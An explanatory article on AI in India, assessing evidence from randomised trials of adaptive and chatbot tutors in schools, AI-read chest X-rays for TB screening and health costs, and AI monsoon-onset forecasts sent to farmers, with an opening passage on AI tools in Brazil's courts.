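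By 2023 the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, had counted about 140 AI projects. The Supreme Federal Court added a text generator called MARIA in late 2024 to draft summaries and reports. In 2023 the council investigated a federal judge over a ruling that contained false precedents generated by ChatGPT. The council's current rules, from 2025, require human supervision and leave the judge responsible for the decision.

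The backlog still grew from about 75 million cases in 2020 to 84 million in 2023, while the courts were adopting these tools. It then fell to about 81 million in 2024, even though new filings reached roughly 39 million that year.

Much of that fall came from a change in policy. Government suits to collect unpaid taxes made up almost a third of the backlog, and many were for small sums owed by people with no assets to seize. In December 2023 the Supreme Federal Court ruled that judges could end low-value tax suits. Two months later, the National Council of Justice told judges to close suits worth less than 10,000 reais (about $2,000) if they had made no useful progress for a year and no assets had been found. Judges then closed millions of them. Tools like Elis can help find such suits quickly, but the policy had to change before judges could close them.

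## Using AI to improve schooling in India

Pitroda asked how AI will improve education but didn't offer an answer. India has unusually good evidence on this from randomised trials, which assign a tool to pupils or schools by lot. In four of these trials, pupils who practised maths with learning software gained roughly 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations (SD) more than the comparison group. One SD is the usual spread of scores, and a gain of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the middle of 100 classmates past about eight of them.

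But the best-studied of these programs reached only about one Indian pupil in 1,000 in 2024–25. Most of this software is also older and simpler than the AI behind chatbots. Results from trials of chatbot tutors abroad have ranged from a solid gain to a loss.

### How far behind pupils are

The latest national figures come from the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), a household survey that the charity Pratham runs in rural India. In 2024 it covered 649,491 children in 605 districts, according to the Ministry of Education's *Leap in Rural School Enrollment* (2025). Surveyors test each child individually and aloud because, according to Pratham, written tests don't suit children who struggle to read.

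| Class | Can read a Class 2 text | Can do basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 33.7% (subtraction) |
| 5 | 48.8% | 30.7% (division) |
| 8 | 71.1% | 45.8% (division) |

After eight years of school, more than half of rural pupils can't divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Government schools do worse than average, and 76% of their Class 3 pupils can't read a Class 2 story (Chettri, 2025, *ASER Report*). The share of all Class 3 pupils who can read such a story fell to 20.5% after the pandemic but has since returned to its 2018 level, according to Printweek's *ASER 2024*. If Pratham kept to its usual autumn schedule this year, new figures should come out in January 2027.

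The problem is harder because pupils in the same class are at very different levels. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) found that the average Class 8 pupil tested in Rajasthan's government schools was at a Class 4 level in maths, with individual pupils ranging from Class 2 to Class 8. If a teacher follows the Class 8 textbook, most pupils won't understand, but going back to long division will bore the best ones. One cause is that until 2019 the law required schools to promote every child each year up to Class 8, regardless of what they had learned.

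### How an adaptive tutor works

An adaptive tutor is a program that gives each pupil different work. It usually runs in a loop:

1. The pupil takes a diagnostic test. After a right answer the next question is harder, and after a wrong one it is easier.
2. The program estimates the pupil's level from the answers.
3. It sets exercises at or just above that level, even if they are years below the pupil's grade.
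4. It marks each answer at once and shows a hint, a video or a worked example after a mistake.
5. It updates the estimate and chooses the next exercise.

A common way to make the estimate is to place pupils and questions on one scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(pupil's ability − question's difficulty))

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the difficulty is two points higher than the pupil's ability, the chance is about 12%. Because a right answer is then unlikely, it raises the program's estimate of the pupil's ability a lot, whereas a right answer to an easy question barely changes it.

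The designers still have to decide how far back to send a pupil who is stuck. Researchers in Andhra Pradesh tested this by giving pupils in the same schools two versions of a maths program. The first went back up to three or four grades, and the second no more than one. Pupils using the first version scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on the program's own tests, according to preliminary results in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials.

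Whether this method counts as AI depends on the definition, though by Pitroda's standard the label hardly matters. The method is decades old and needs no chatbot and very little computing power.

### What a language model adds

Older programs can only show prewritten hints. A tutor built on a large language model can identify from a pupil's working that she added the denominators of two fractions, and explain why that fails. It can also answer her next question at almost no extra cost. In *StudentBench* (2026), a trial using material from the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Those students are very different from a 12-year-old who can't subtract, but the trial suggests that the models' ability to explain is no longer the main obstacle.

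Pupils may let the model do the work for them. In a trial in a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those pupils did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) points out that a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm. A model can also hallucinate, and a pupil who is four years behind may not know enough to notice.

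### What Indian trials have found

| Place | Program | Size | Length | Gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | Mindspark, after school | 619 pupils | 4.5 months | 0.37 SD |
| Rajasthan | Mindspark, in school | 80 schools | 18 months | 0.22 SD |
| Andhra Pradesh | ConveGenius, in school | 120 schools | About 17 months | 0.43 SD |
| Uttar Pradesh | Khan Academy with a coordinator | 83 schools | 31 weeks | 0.33–0.44 SD |

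The landmark study is a trial in Delhi that Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian published in 2019. They held a lottery for free places at after-school centres that used Mindspark, an adaptive program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives. The winners gained 0.23 standard deviations in Hindi. But an assistant taught small groups for half of each 90-minute session, and the lottery's losers got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the additional time and attention. The centres cost $180 per pupil per year.

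Muralidharan and Singh then tested a cheaper version in Rajasthan between 2017 and 2020. Forty schools replaced a quarter to a half of their maths and Hindi lessons with sessions in a computer lab, where pupils often shared a machine. The gain of 0.22 SD in maths was about half of what pupils in the other 40 schools learned in the same 18 months. This result is better than a comparison with Delhi's suggests, because ordinary schools achieved it with whole classes and mostly within normal hours. But replacing lessons with software can easily go wrong. In an earlier Indian trial by Leigh Linden, pupils who left normal classes for computer lessons learned less.

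The Rajasthan pupils did no better in their school exams, though. Over 97% of the maths questions that Mindspark gave Class 8 pupils were below Class 8 level, while the exam covered the Class 8 syllabus. A pupil who moves from Class 4 to Class 6 maths will probably still fail that exam, even though they have learned a great deal. This is as much a political problem as an educational one, because parents and ministers look at exam results.

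Among state-run programmes, Andhra Pradesh's has the most impressive result. The state gave about 500 schools 30 tablets each, with learning software, and told teachers to use them for two of the eight weekly maths periods. A team led by the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer compared 60 schools that had the software with 60 that didn't. Pupils who used it learned about 2.3 times as fast, according to EducationWorld. *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025), from the UChicago Center in Delhi, describes this as nearly two extra years of learning in about 17 months.

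Measuring gains in "years of learning" makes them look larger where schools teach slowly. If 0.43 SD equals 1.9 years, pupils in these schools normally gain only about 0.23 SD a year. The pupils also took the final test on tablets, which may have favoured those who had used tablets every week. The researchers have since compared tablet and paper tests to check this. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would be a good result for two periods a week.

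Government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh had free access to Khan Academy, an American maths site, but only 44% of registered pupils opened it even once in the 2023–24 school year. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) report a trial that gave 28 schools a full-time coordinator who protected the weekly sessions, fixed technical faults and watched pupils' progress. Use rose to 47 minutes a week, compared with seven in the other schools.

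The gain was 0.44 standard deviations, or 0.33 with the six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test included. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy, and more than 40% of pupils missed the final test, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The coordinators almost certainly mattered, since both groups had the same software.

de Barros and Ganimian (2023) tested whether computer exercises help pupils more when they match each pupil's level. The 1,528 pupils, in Rajasthan, all used the same program, but half could open only exercises for their own grade, while the other half got exercises at their own level. Matching the exercises to pupils' levels had no effect on average, but weak pupils gained 0.22 standard deviations from it. Personalised work thus seems to help most where pupils are furthest behind, as so many are in India.

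### Three chatbot tutors abroad

None of the Indian trials tested a language-model tutor. Three trials reported in 2026 did, with very different results:

| Place | When pupils used the tutor | What the comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In half of maths lessons, led by the teacher | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | When they chose to, during compulsory practice | Remedial lessons, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
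| Maryland | Alongside a university course | The same course without the tutor | −0.37 SD |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports on an eight-week study of 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs with Google's Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages. The plausible effect on test scores ranges from almost nothing (0.03 SD) to nearly half an SD. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm set and marked the tests.

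Stronger pupils gained most in the trial. Its figures suggest that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. This is a concern for anyone hoping to use such a tutor for the Indian pupils who are furthest behind. Mindspark, by contrast, helped weak and strong pupils about equally.

The Tennessee pupils had Khanmigo, an AI tutor that appears alongside Khan Academy's exercises and coaches without giving answers. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Because pupils used the tutor so little, this is weak evidence against AI tutoring, but their low use is fairly strong evidence that easy access to help isn't enough to make pupils ask for it.

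*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a University of Maryland study by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 students. Those with access to the tutor participated much less in the course's online activities (by 0.90 SD) and got lower grades, most likely because the tutor replaced work that was helping them. The grade loss is less certain than it first appears, because it shrinks to 0.29 SD across all courses, which is not statistically significant by the usual test, and only 30 instructors took part.

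University students can benefit from AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students and found that learning improved when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. In the successful trials, a teacher or coordinator decided how AI fitted into the lesson. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a maths experiment. The AI tutor looked most promising when the program also made pupils practise until they got several answers right in a row.

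### What Indian governments are doing

The central government has put most of its visible effort into teaching pupils about AI rather than using AI to teach. The Central Board of Secondary Education, the main national exam board, has offered AI as an optional subject since 2019. In October 2025 the education ministry said schools would teach AI and computational thinking from Class 3, starting in the 2026–27 school year. This may be worthwhile, but most Class 3 pupils can't yet read their textbooks.

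States have done more with tutoring software. Andhra Pradesh now uses its program in more than 1,200 schools, and in 2024–25 Mindspark had 266,000 pupils in 2,217 government schools across 13 states. But a planned roll-out of Mindspark to over 2,600 schools in Andhra Pradesh never happened, according to the Global Innovation Fund's *EI Investment Assessment Executive Summary*.

In a February 2026 interview, which the prime minister's office published as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*, Modi said AI learning platforms in Indian languages were already helping pupils in rural and government schools. That is true, but he gave no figures, and the known figures are small for a country with about 250 million school pupils. He also mentioned a national centre of excellence for AI in education, which the 2025 budget promised Rs 500 crore, or about Rs 20 per pupil.

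In August 2025 OpenAI promised about 500,000 ChatGPT licences for Indian teachers and students, some through the education ministry for teachers in government schools. There seems to be no published trial of how these licences affected learning. Given the results from Turkey and Maryland, the government would be wise to run one before it distributes more.

### Costs and practical limits

In Rajasthan the program cost $41 a pupil in its first year and $25 in its third, including computers. Without the computers, the third year cost about $11. The state was spending $565 a year on each pupil in its government schools, so $25 would add a little over 4%. At $25 each, covering 100 million pupils would cost $2.5 billion a year, about twice the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

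Many schools also lack the equipment. In 2024–25 about 94% of Indian schools had electricity, but only 65% had a computer and 64% had internet access. Even schools with internet access may not have a connection that works throughout the school day. In the Uttar Pradesh trial, five of the 28 schools with a coordinator dropped out because of missing devices, poor internet or too little support. Adaptive programs can store their exercises on a tablet, whereas most chatbot tutors need an internet connection.

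Language limits chatbots in schools too, and a text chat is of little use to a child who can't read in any language. Google and Fab AI suspect that reading was one barrier for weaker pupils in Sierra Leone. A voice tutor might get round this barrier if it can recognise the speech of a seven-year-old with a rural accent in a noisy room.

Staff time may be the hardest limit. When Rajasthan cut costs by sharing each lab assistant among three or four schools, use of the software fell by about half, though it recovered within months after the organisers intervened. Teachers attended only about half of the lab sessions that observers visited. India also has around 100,000 schools with a single teacher, who can't take one class to the computers without leaving the others unsupervised.

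## Using AI to lower the cost of healthcare in India

Pitroda asked Jha whether AI could lower the cost of the health system. AI has made some tests cheaper in India, and software that reads chest X-rays has helped health workers find tuberculosis (TB) with far fewer laboratory tests. But there is no good evidence yet that AI has reduced what patients pay or what the country spends on health.

"Cost" could mean at least four things here:

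- the price of one test, such as reading an X-ray;
- the cost of finding one person who is ill, including the tests on everybody who turns out to be healthy;
- what the patient pays, including travel and lost wages;
- what the whole country spends on health.

Cheaper tests can increase total spending on healthcare. If software lowers the cost of a test, the government may run many more tests, find more patients and then have to treat them.

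### What Indians spend on health

India spent Rs 6,373 per person on health in 2022–23, and households paid 43.4% of it out of pocket, not counting insurance premiums. These figures come from the latest official accounts, the National Health Systems Resource Centre's *National Health Accounts Estimates for India 2022-23* (2026).

Indians paid 64.2% of the country's health spending out of pocket in 2013–14. NDTV's *Public health spend nearly triples in a decade* emphasizes how far that share has fallen since, while South First's *As public health spending fell in 2022-23, Indians paid 6.4% more* (2026) emphasizes its rise from 39.4% in the latest year. Both accounts are accurate. Government health spending per person fell by 12% that year, probably because the pandemic was ending.

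Cheaper diagnosis alone can't cut healthcare bills by much. Laboratory and imaging services accounted for only 3.6% of current health spending, compared with 37.6% for hospital stays and 21% for medicines that patients bought separately. That figure seems to cover only independent laboratories, so the true share for tests is higher. Even so, software that shortened hospital stays would save far more than software that reads X-rays. The government also uses AI to look for fraudulent claims in its hospital insurance scheme, which could reduce spending directly, but it doesn't seem to have published the savings.

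### The shortage of doctors

India has about 1.4 million registered doctors of modern medicine. The government's usual figure of one doctor for every 811 people includes practitioners of ayurveda, homeopathy and other traditional systems, and assumes that 80% of all registered practitioners are available. Without the traditional practitioners, the figure is about one doctor for every 1,300 people.

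Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading scans, are much scarcer. A common estimate is that India has 20,000, or about one for every 70,000 people. The United States has roughly eight times as many per person. Most Indian radiologists work in cities, so without AI, a scan at a rural clinic is often read by a general doctor or not read at all. In such a clinic, the software adds a new service and its cost instead of replacing a more expensive service.

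### How a cheap test saves expensive ones

The best way to confirm TB is a molecular test, which looks for the bacterium's genetic material in a patient's sputum. This test costs much more than reading an X-ray, so health workers can use X-rays to choose whom to test.

Suppose they X-ray 10,000 people, of whom 50 have TB. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the people who are ill. Its specificity is 80%, so it correctly clears 80% of the healthy people and wrongly flags the other 20%:

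50 × 90% = 45 ill people flagged

9,950 × 20% = 1,990 healthy people flagged

45 + 1,990 = 2,035 people who need a laboratory test

2,035 ÷ 45 = about 45 laboratory tests per case found

Testing all 10,000 people would take 200 laboratory tests per case. The software cuts that by more than three quarters, but it misses five of the 50 people who are ill. Those five may go home reassured, delay seeing a doctor when they start to cough, and infect their families. The software scores each X-ray, and health workers can lower the score at which they order a test. They would then miss fewer cases but test more healthy people. They can also test anyone with symptoms, whatever the X-ray shows.

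The number of tests per case depends heavily on how common the disease is:

| People with TB among 10,000 | Cases found | People flagged | Laboratory tests per case found | Tests per case if everyone is tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 2,035 | 45 | 200 |
| 10 | 9 | 2,007 | 223 | 1,000 |

Where only ten people are ill, the software still flags almost as many healthy people but finds only a fifth as many cases. Screening therefore makes the most sense where TB is common, such as in crowded slums.

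A government-funded study by Raval, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening*, put the cost of reading one X-ray at Rs 100 for a radiologist and Rs 30 or Rs 22 for two AI products, qXR and Genki. To see what this does to the cost of finding a case, assume that taking an X-ray costs Rs 100, that a laboratory test costs Rs 800, and that radiologists are as accurate as the software. In the example with 50 ill people:

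| Method | Total cost | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test for everyone | Rs 8.0 million | Rs 160,000 |
| X-rays read by radiologists | Rs 3.6 million | Rs 81,000 |
| X-rays read by AI at Rs 30 | Rs 2.9 million | Rs 65,000 |

The software cuts the cost of each reading by 70% but the cost of finding each case by only about 20%, because most of the money goes on X-rays and laboratory tests. Including vans and staff, which these figures omit, would make the percentage saving even smaller.

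Genki's cost of Rs 22 a reading also depends on heavy use, because its costs are mostly fixed. The six centres in the study each X-rayed more than 15,000 people a year. At a site that X-rayed 2,700 a year, the same fixed costs would come to about Rs 109 a reading, slightly more than the radiologist costs. qXR doesn't have this problem because it charges per scan.

### AI-read X-rays in the TB programme

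Three field studies show how this has worked in the national TB programme:

| Place | People or X-rays screened | TB cases found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi slums | 168,568 | 877 | None |
| Five districts of Tamil Nadu | 54,410 | 341 | 163 cases from 44,775 X-rays in five districts without AI |
| Three public hospitals and health centres in Chhattisgarh | 2,745 | 162 | Same months a year earlier |

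The Delhi programme ran 3,566 screening camps between July 2025 and March 2026 and invited everyone aged 15 or over, with or without symptoms. According to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), the software flagged 18,377 people, and 92% of them completed a laboratory test. That is about 19 tests for each of the 877 cases found, far fewer than in the example, because the software flagged only 11% of the people screened.

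Nobody routinely tested the people with clear X-rays, so the number of missed cases is unknown. The programme also needed about four camps to find each case, and those camps could easily cost more than the software.

Health workers in Delhi would otherwise have given laboratory tests mostly to people with symptoms, which is cheaper than testing everyone but misses many cases. In India's national TB survey, more than 40% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB reported no typical symptoms.

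The best comparison comes from Tamil Nadu. *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* (Frederick, Kubendiran et al., 2025) compared districts where the AI tool Genki read the X-rays in mobile vans with districts where medical officers read them. Screening in the AI districts found twice as many TB cases with 9% fewer sputum samples. It took 57 samples to find each laboratory-confirmed case, compared with 180 in the other districts.

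However, the researchers did not choose the districts at random, and TB may have been more common in the districts with AI. Some of the researchers work for Genki's maker, DeepTek. The researchers report a sensitivity of 93%, but this is probably too high, since people the software cleared were less likely to get a sputum test, which could have found cases it missed.

The Chhattisgarh study took place in mainly tribal districts without digital X-ray machines. Coordinators photographed X-ray films with ordinary smartphones and uploaded the photos to qXR. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) report that registered TB cases rose from 96 to 173, but caution that a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the increase. Several of them work for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

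A screening drive at a Delhi college found a lower rate of TB than the one in 192 found in the slums, as one would expect among students. Officials X-rayed 1,594 people and found five with TB, or one in 319, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi launches TB screening drive in colleges* (2026). Five cases are too few for a firm comparison, and it is unclear whether the college drive used AI.

The Indian government's TB campaign took more than 110 million chest X-rays and found 4.86 million cases between December 2024 and November 2026, according to Open Magazine's *India’s TB Mortality Fell 38%* (2026). India already recorded about 2.5 million TB cases a year, so the campaign's total looks like the usual caseload for two years. The 1.5 million people who had TB without symptoms are a better measure of what screening added, although some of them would have seen a doctor later anyway. The ministry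 did not say how many of the X-rays AI read.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness, and patients often notice nothing until late. India has roughly 100 million people with diabetes, far too many for its eye specialists to examine every year. Instead, a health worker can photograph the retina, and software can check the image for signs of damage such as bleeding. Only patients with worrying images then need to see a specialist.

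MadhuNetrAI, the government's AI tool for diabetic eye disease, lets health workers without specialist training do the screening. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) lists it among the tools in use but gives no figures for its accuracy or the number of patients it has reached. According to PMIndia, Modi said in February that AI was helping to detect the disease at primary and district health centres, but he gave no figures either.

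The evidence is better for a Google tool that had screened more than 600,000 patients at 45 Indian sites. Arthur Brant and colleagues, many of them at Google, checked a sample of about 4,500 patients in 2025 and found that the software had caught 97% of the most serious cases. That is impressive for routine use, but it doesn't show how many patients were then treated or kept their sight.

### Advice for telemedicine doctors

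The largest use of AI in Indian healthcare is in eSanjeevani, the government's free telemedicine service. A patient typically goes to a local health centre, where a health worker enters the symptoms and connects the patient to a doctor by video. Software suggests possible diagnoses, and the doctor makes the final diagnosis.

The health ministry counts 282 million consultations that used these suggestions between April 2023 and early 2026, or around 270,000 a day. It says the suggestions made consultations better and more consistent but gives no measurements. The count doesn't show how often doctors read the suggestions or whether the suggestions changed a diagnosis.

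New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, credits "AI-based telemedicine" with reducing travel and waiting. This can save a farm labourer a day's wages and the bus fare to the district hospital, but a video call would save just as much without the AI. The AI would lower costs further if it helped doctors see more patients in a day or order fewer unnecessary tests, and the government could check its own records for both effects.

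### Whether finding more disease saves money

A successful screening programme finds people who need treatment, so spending usually rises at first. Treating TB early will probably save some of that money later, because it can prevent new cases. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that one untreated patient can infect 10 to 15 people a year. The government provides TB drugs free, so screening can raise public spending while sparing families a long illness and lost income.

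The case is weaker for diseases that don't spread. Laser treatment that may save a diabetic from blindness is well worth paying for, but it won't necessarily reduce the health budget. Some treatment will also be unnecessary. In Chhattisgarh, doctors diagnosed 82 of the 162 TB patients from their symptoms and other signs, without laboratory confirmation. Any who didn't have TB faced months of drugs they didn't need.

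Another objection is that India is short of treatment and staff rather than diagnoses. TB is partly an exception because the country already has a national system for treating it. Treatment succeeds in 94% of patients whose TB responds to the standard drugs, according to Open Magazine. Eye disease is harder because diagnosing more patients from retinal photographs doesn't increase the number of surgeons available to treat them.

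Even for TB, people still have to run the camps and collect the sputum. Each site in Chhattisgarh had its own trained coordinator, but an ordinary clinic might not be able to spare someone for that job. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) also describes the difficulty of fitting AI into the routines of already stretched health workers.

### The government's strategy and the approval rules

The health minister, J.P. Nadda, launched India's national strategy for AI in healthcare at the Delhi summit on 17 February 2026. The World Health Organization's Catharina Boehme praised India as the first country in its region to have such a strategy, according to New Kerala's *India Launches National Health AI Strategy, WHO Hails as Global Benchmark* (2026). The strategy is further evidence against Pitroda's claim that India has no AI policy.

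The strategy is guidance and doesn't bind anyone. Its main recommendations are that:

- regulators should demand more evidence for tools that influence diagnosis or treatment than for administrative software;
- developers should train and test their systems on data that represents the people who will use them;
- legal responsibility should depend on whether the developer, supplier or user caused the harm;
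- health bodies should keep checking tools after deployment, since their accuracy can decline.

The older, binding rules are the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which sort devices, including medical software, into four classes from A (low risk) to D (high risk). The national drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, licenses manufacturers of the two riskier classes, while state authorities handle the others. Both qXR and Genki have the national regulator's approval. Approval concerns safety and performance, so a state health department can't use it to judge whether a tool will save money.

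#### Patients unlike those in the training data

An AI system can do well in one hospital and badly in another where the patients are older or the X-ray machine is different. In Tamil Nadu, Genki's sensitivity was 93% overall but 81% in people over 75, and its specificity was 83% overall but 66% in that age group. This matters because older people make up a large share of any clinic's patients.

Indian health bodies can reduce the problem by testing products locally before they buy. The government launched the BODH platform for this purpose alongside its national strategy for AI in healthcare. BODH tests models on varied Indian health data without sharing the data with developers, according to News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026). The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur built it with the National Health Authority, as Ashoka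 University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026) reports. BODH will be most useful if the government publishes the results and requires suppliers to take part.

#### Patients' records

Medical records can reveal an HIV infection, a pregnancy or a mental illness, and an insurer or employer could misuse this information. Criminals also target hospitals. In November 2022 a cyberattack forced the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, the country's best-known public hospital, to work on paper for about two weeks.

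The strategy relies on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and on a national health-records system that shares data only with the patient's consent. Most of the act's duties were due to take effect only in 2027, under rules the government issued in November 2025. Consent is also a limited protection for poor patients, who may not feel free to refuse a form at the only clinic they can afford. Ethics committees can also waive written consent for research, as one in Tamil Nadu did for the analysis of 56,739 people's X-rays and records. Such waivers are common for studies of existing records and can serve patients well, but they make it more important for hospitals to remove names and limit who can see the data.

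## Using AI to help Indian farmers

Pitroda asked how AI will help farmers. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million of them, so it already uses AI in farming on a large scale, but the benefit to farmers is less certain. A randomised trial in Telangana found that an accurate monsoon forecast changed what farmers planted and slightly increased what their families ate, though that forecast did not come from the AI models used in 2025. Farm chatbots have handled millions of questions, but nobody seems to have shown that they raise yields or incomes.

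### What AI could change on a small farm

A farmer has to decide when to sow, what to plant, how to treat pests and when to sell. Weather forecasts can help mainly with the first two decisions. Software can identify a pest from a phone photograph, and the agriculture ministry has had a system for this since 2024. Price forecasts might help a farmer decide whether to sell at harvest or wait.

Even good advice can't add much to a very small income. The average Indian farm was just over one hectare in the 2015–16 agricultural census. In a government survey of 2018–19, the average farm household earned about Rs 10,200 a month, of which only Rs 3,800 came from crops. A 10% rise in crop income would have added Rs 380 a month.

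Some farmers also can't act on what they learn. A farmer who has borrowed from a trader may have to sell to him at harvest, whatever prices an app predicts. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that roughly half of India's cultivated area depends on rain alone. In early 2025, chilli prices fell to around half their level of a year or two before, so a grower who had followed perfect advice on pests could still have lost money.

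### Why the start of the monsoon matters

Farmers without irrigation sow their main crop, called kharif, when the monsoon arrives, usually in June or July. If they sow after a few days of early rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die and the farmers have to buy seed again. If they wait too long, the growing season is shorter.

A monsoon that starts three weeks late cuts rice yields by roughly 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. These averages are modest, but a farmer who loses a whole sowing suffers far more.

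For years, the only public forecast of the monsoon's onset with several weeks' notice was the India Meteorological Department's (IMD) forecast for Kerala, in the far south. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that the onset date in Kerala has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere. A farmer in Bihar could therefore learn very little from the forecast about when the rains would start there.

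### How an AI weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It starts from the latest measurements of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture, then solves the equations of physics to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It needs a supercomputer to repeat this the thousands of times required to forecast next week's weather.

An AI model skips most of the equations. Its developers train it on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then feed each prediction back in to get the next one. Training is expensive, but a trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single GPU, according to Outlook Business. Some models are hybrids. Google's NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses neural networks for processes too small for its boxes, such as cloud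 formation.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models and one leading physics-based model predict when the rains start in central India. Up to 15 days ahead, most of the models' forecasts were about two days closer to the true date than a forecast based on the historical average. Beyond that, most were no better than the average. The physics-based model was among the best, so AI's main advantage here is that it takes little computing power to run and to test on past years.

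### What the government sent in 2025

In May and June, India's agriculture ministry sent farmers in 13 states text messages forecasting the chance that the rains would start in the coming weeks. A team at the University of Chicago produced the forecasts and updated them weekly. The number of recipients was about a quarter of the number of farms in India.

The team used a definition of onset designed for sowing. The local monsoon begins with the first five-day wet spell that meets two conditions:

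- it brings at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that area;
- no ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within 30 days.

They counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, because farmers don't regard rain in April or May as the monsoon.

AI models can't yet predict dry spells that far ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined NeuralGCM and a European AI model, AIFS, with 124 years of rainfall records. They also allowed for something every farmer knows, which is whether the rains have started yet. In one area of central India, the historical chance that they start in the week after 26 June is 9%. But in about 79% of years they have started by then. If they haven't, the chance is much higher:

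9% ÷ (100% − 79%) = about 42%

A forecast that ignored this would be worse than the farmer's own guess. Aitken and colleagues found that the AI models alone did not beat that guess at some longer lead times, while the combination beat it up to four weeks ahead.

#### How accurate it was

The 2025 season was a hard test for both AI models because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models had predicted the pause in forecasts that started from the weather on 20 May. Farmers who trusted these forecasts would have known not to sow after the first rain.

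The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical average. This score measures the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. For example, a 70% forecast of something that happens has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The 20% slightly overstates the forecast's skill, because the historical average does badly in unusual years and doesn't account for whether the rains have started. From 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast was about 15% better one week ahead than a baseline that does account for this, and its advantage was smaller at longer range.

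The forecasts were also coarse and sometimes late. Each covered a square about 200 km across, which can contain thousands of villages. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts, the rains had started before the first message went out.

#### Whether farmers used it

The government says that 31% to 52% of farmers in follow-up surveys adjusted their planting decisions, according to Agritimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). Applying the lower share to all 38 million recipients gives about 12 million farmers who acted on the forecasts, which is probably too high. Many recipients may never have read the text, and the ministry's call centres conducted surveys in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh, where some farmers may have given the answer they thought the caller wanted.

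The surveys can't show whether the changes benefited farmers. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes an experiment in Odisha, where the organisers randomly chose 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) to receive voice calls as well as texts. Farmers in the other 61 received texts only. The experiment can show whether adding calls works better than texts alone, but not whether the forecasts themselves help, because every farmer in it was due to receive one.

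### The weak monsoon of 2026

The IMD introduced an AI system of its own in May 2026. According to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026), it combines conventional models with AI, and every Wednesday it gives the chances of monsoon onset up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. A block is much smaller than the squares used in 2025. The IMD puts the error at about four days but does not say how far ahead those forecasts were made. An error of that size would be excellent four weeks ahead but poor a few days ahead.

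Rainfall the following season, from June to September, was 12.6% below the long-term average and the fourth-lowest since 2001, according to Hindustan Times' *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001* (2026). Shagun (2026) reports in *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable* that by mid-July, farmers had sown 16% less land than a year earlier.

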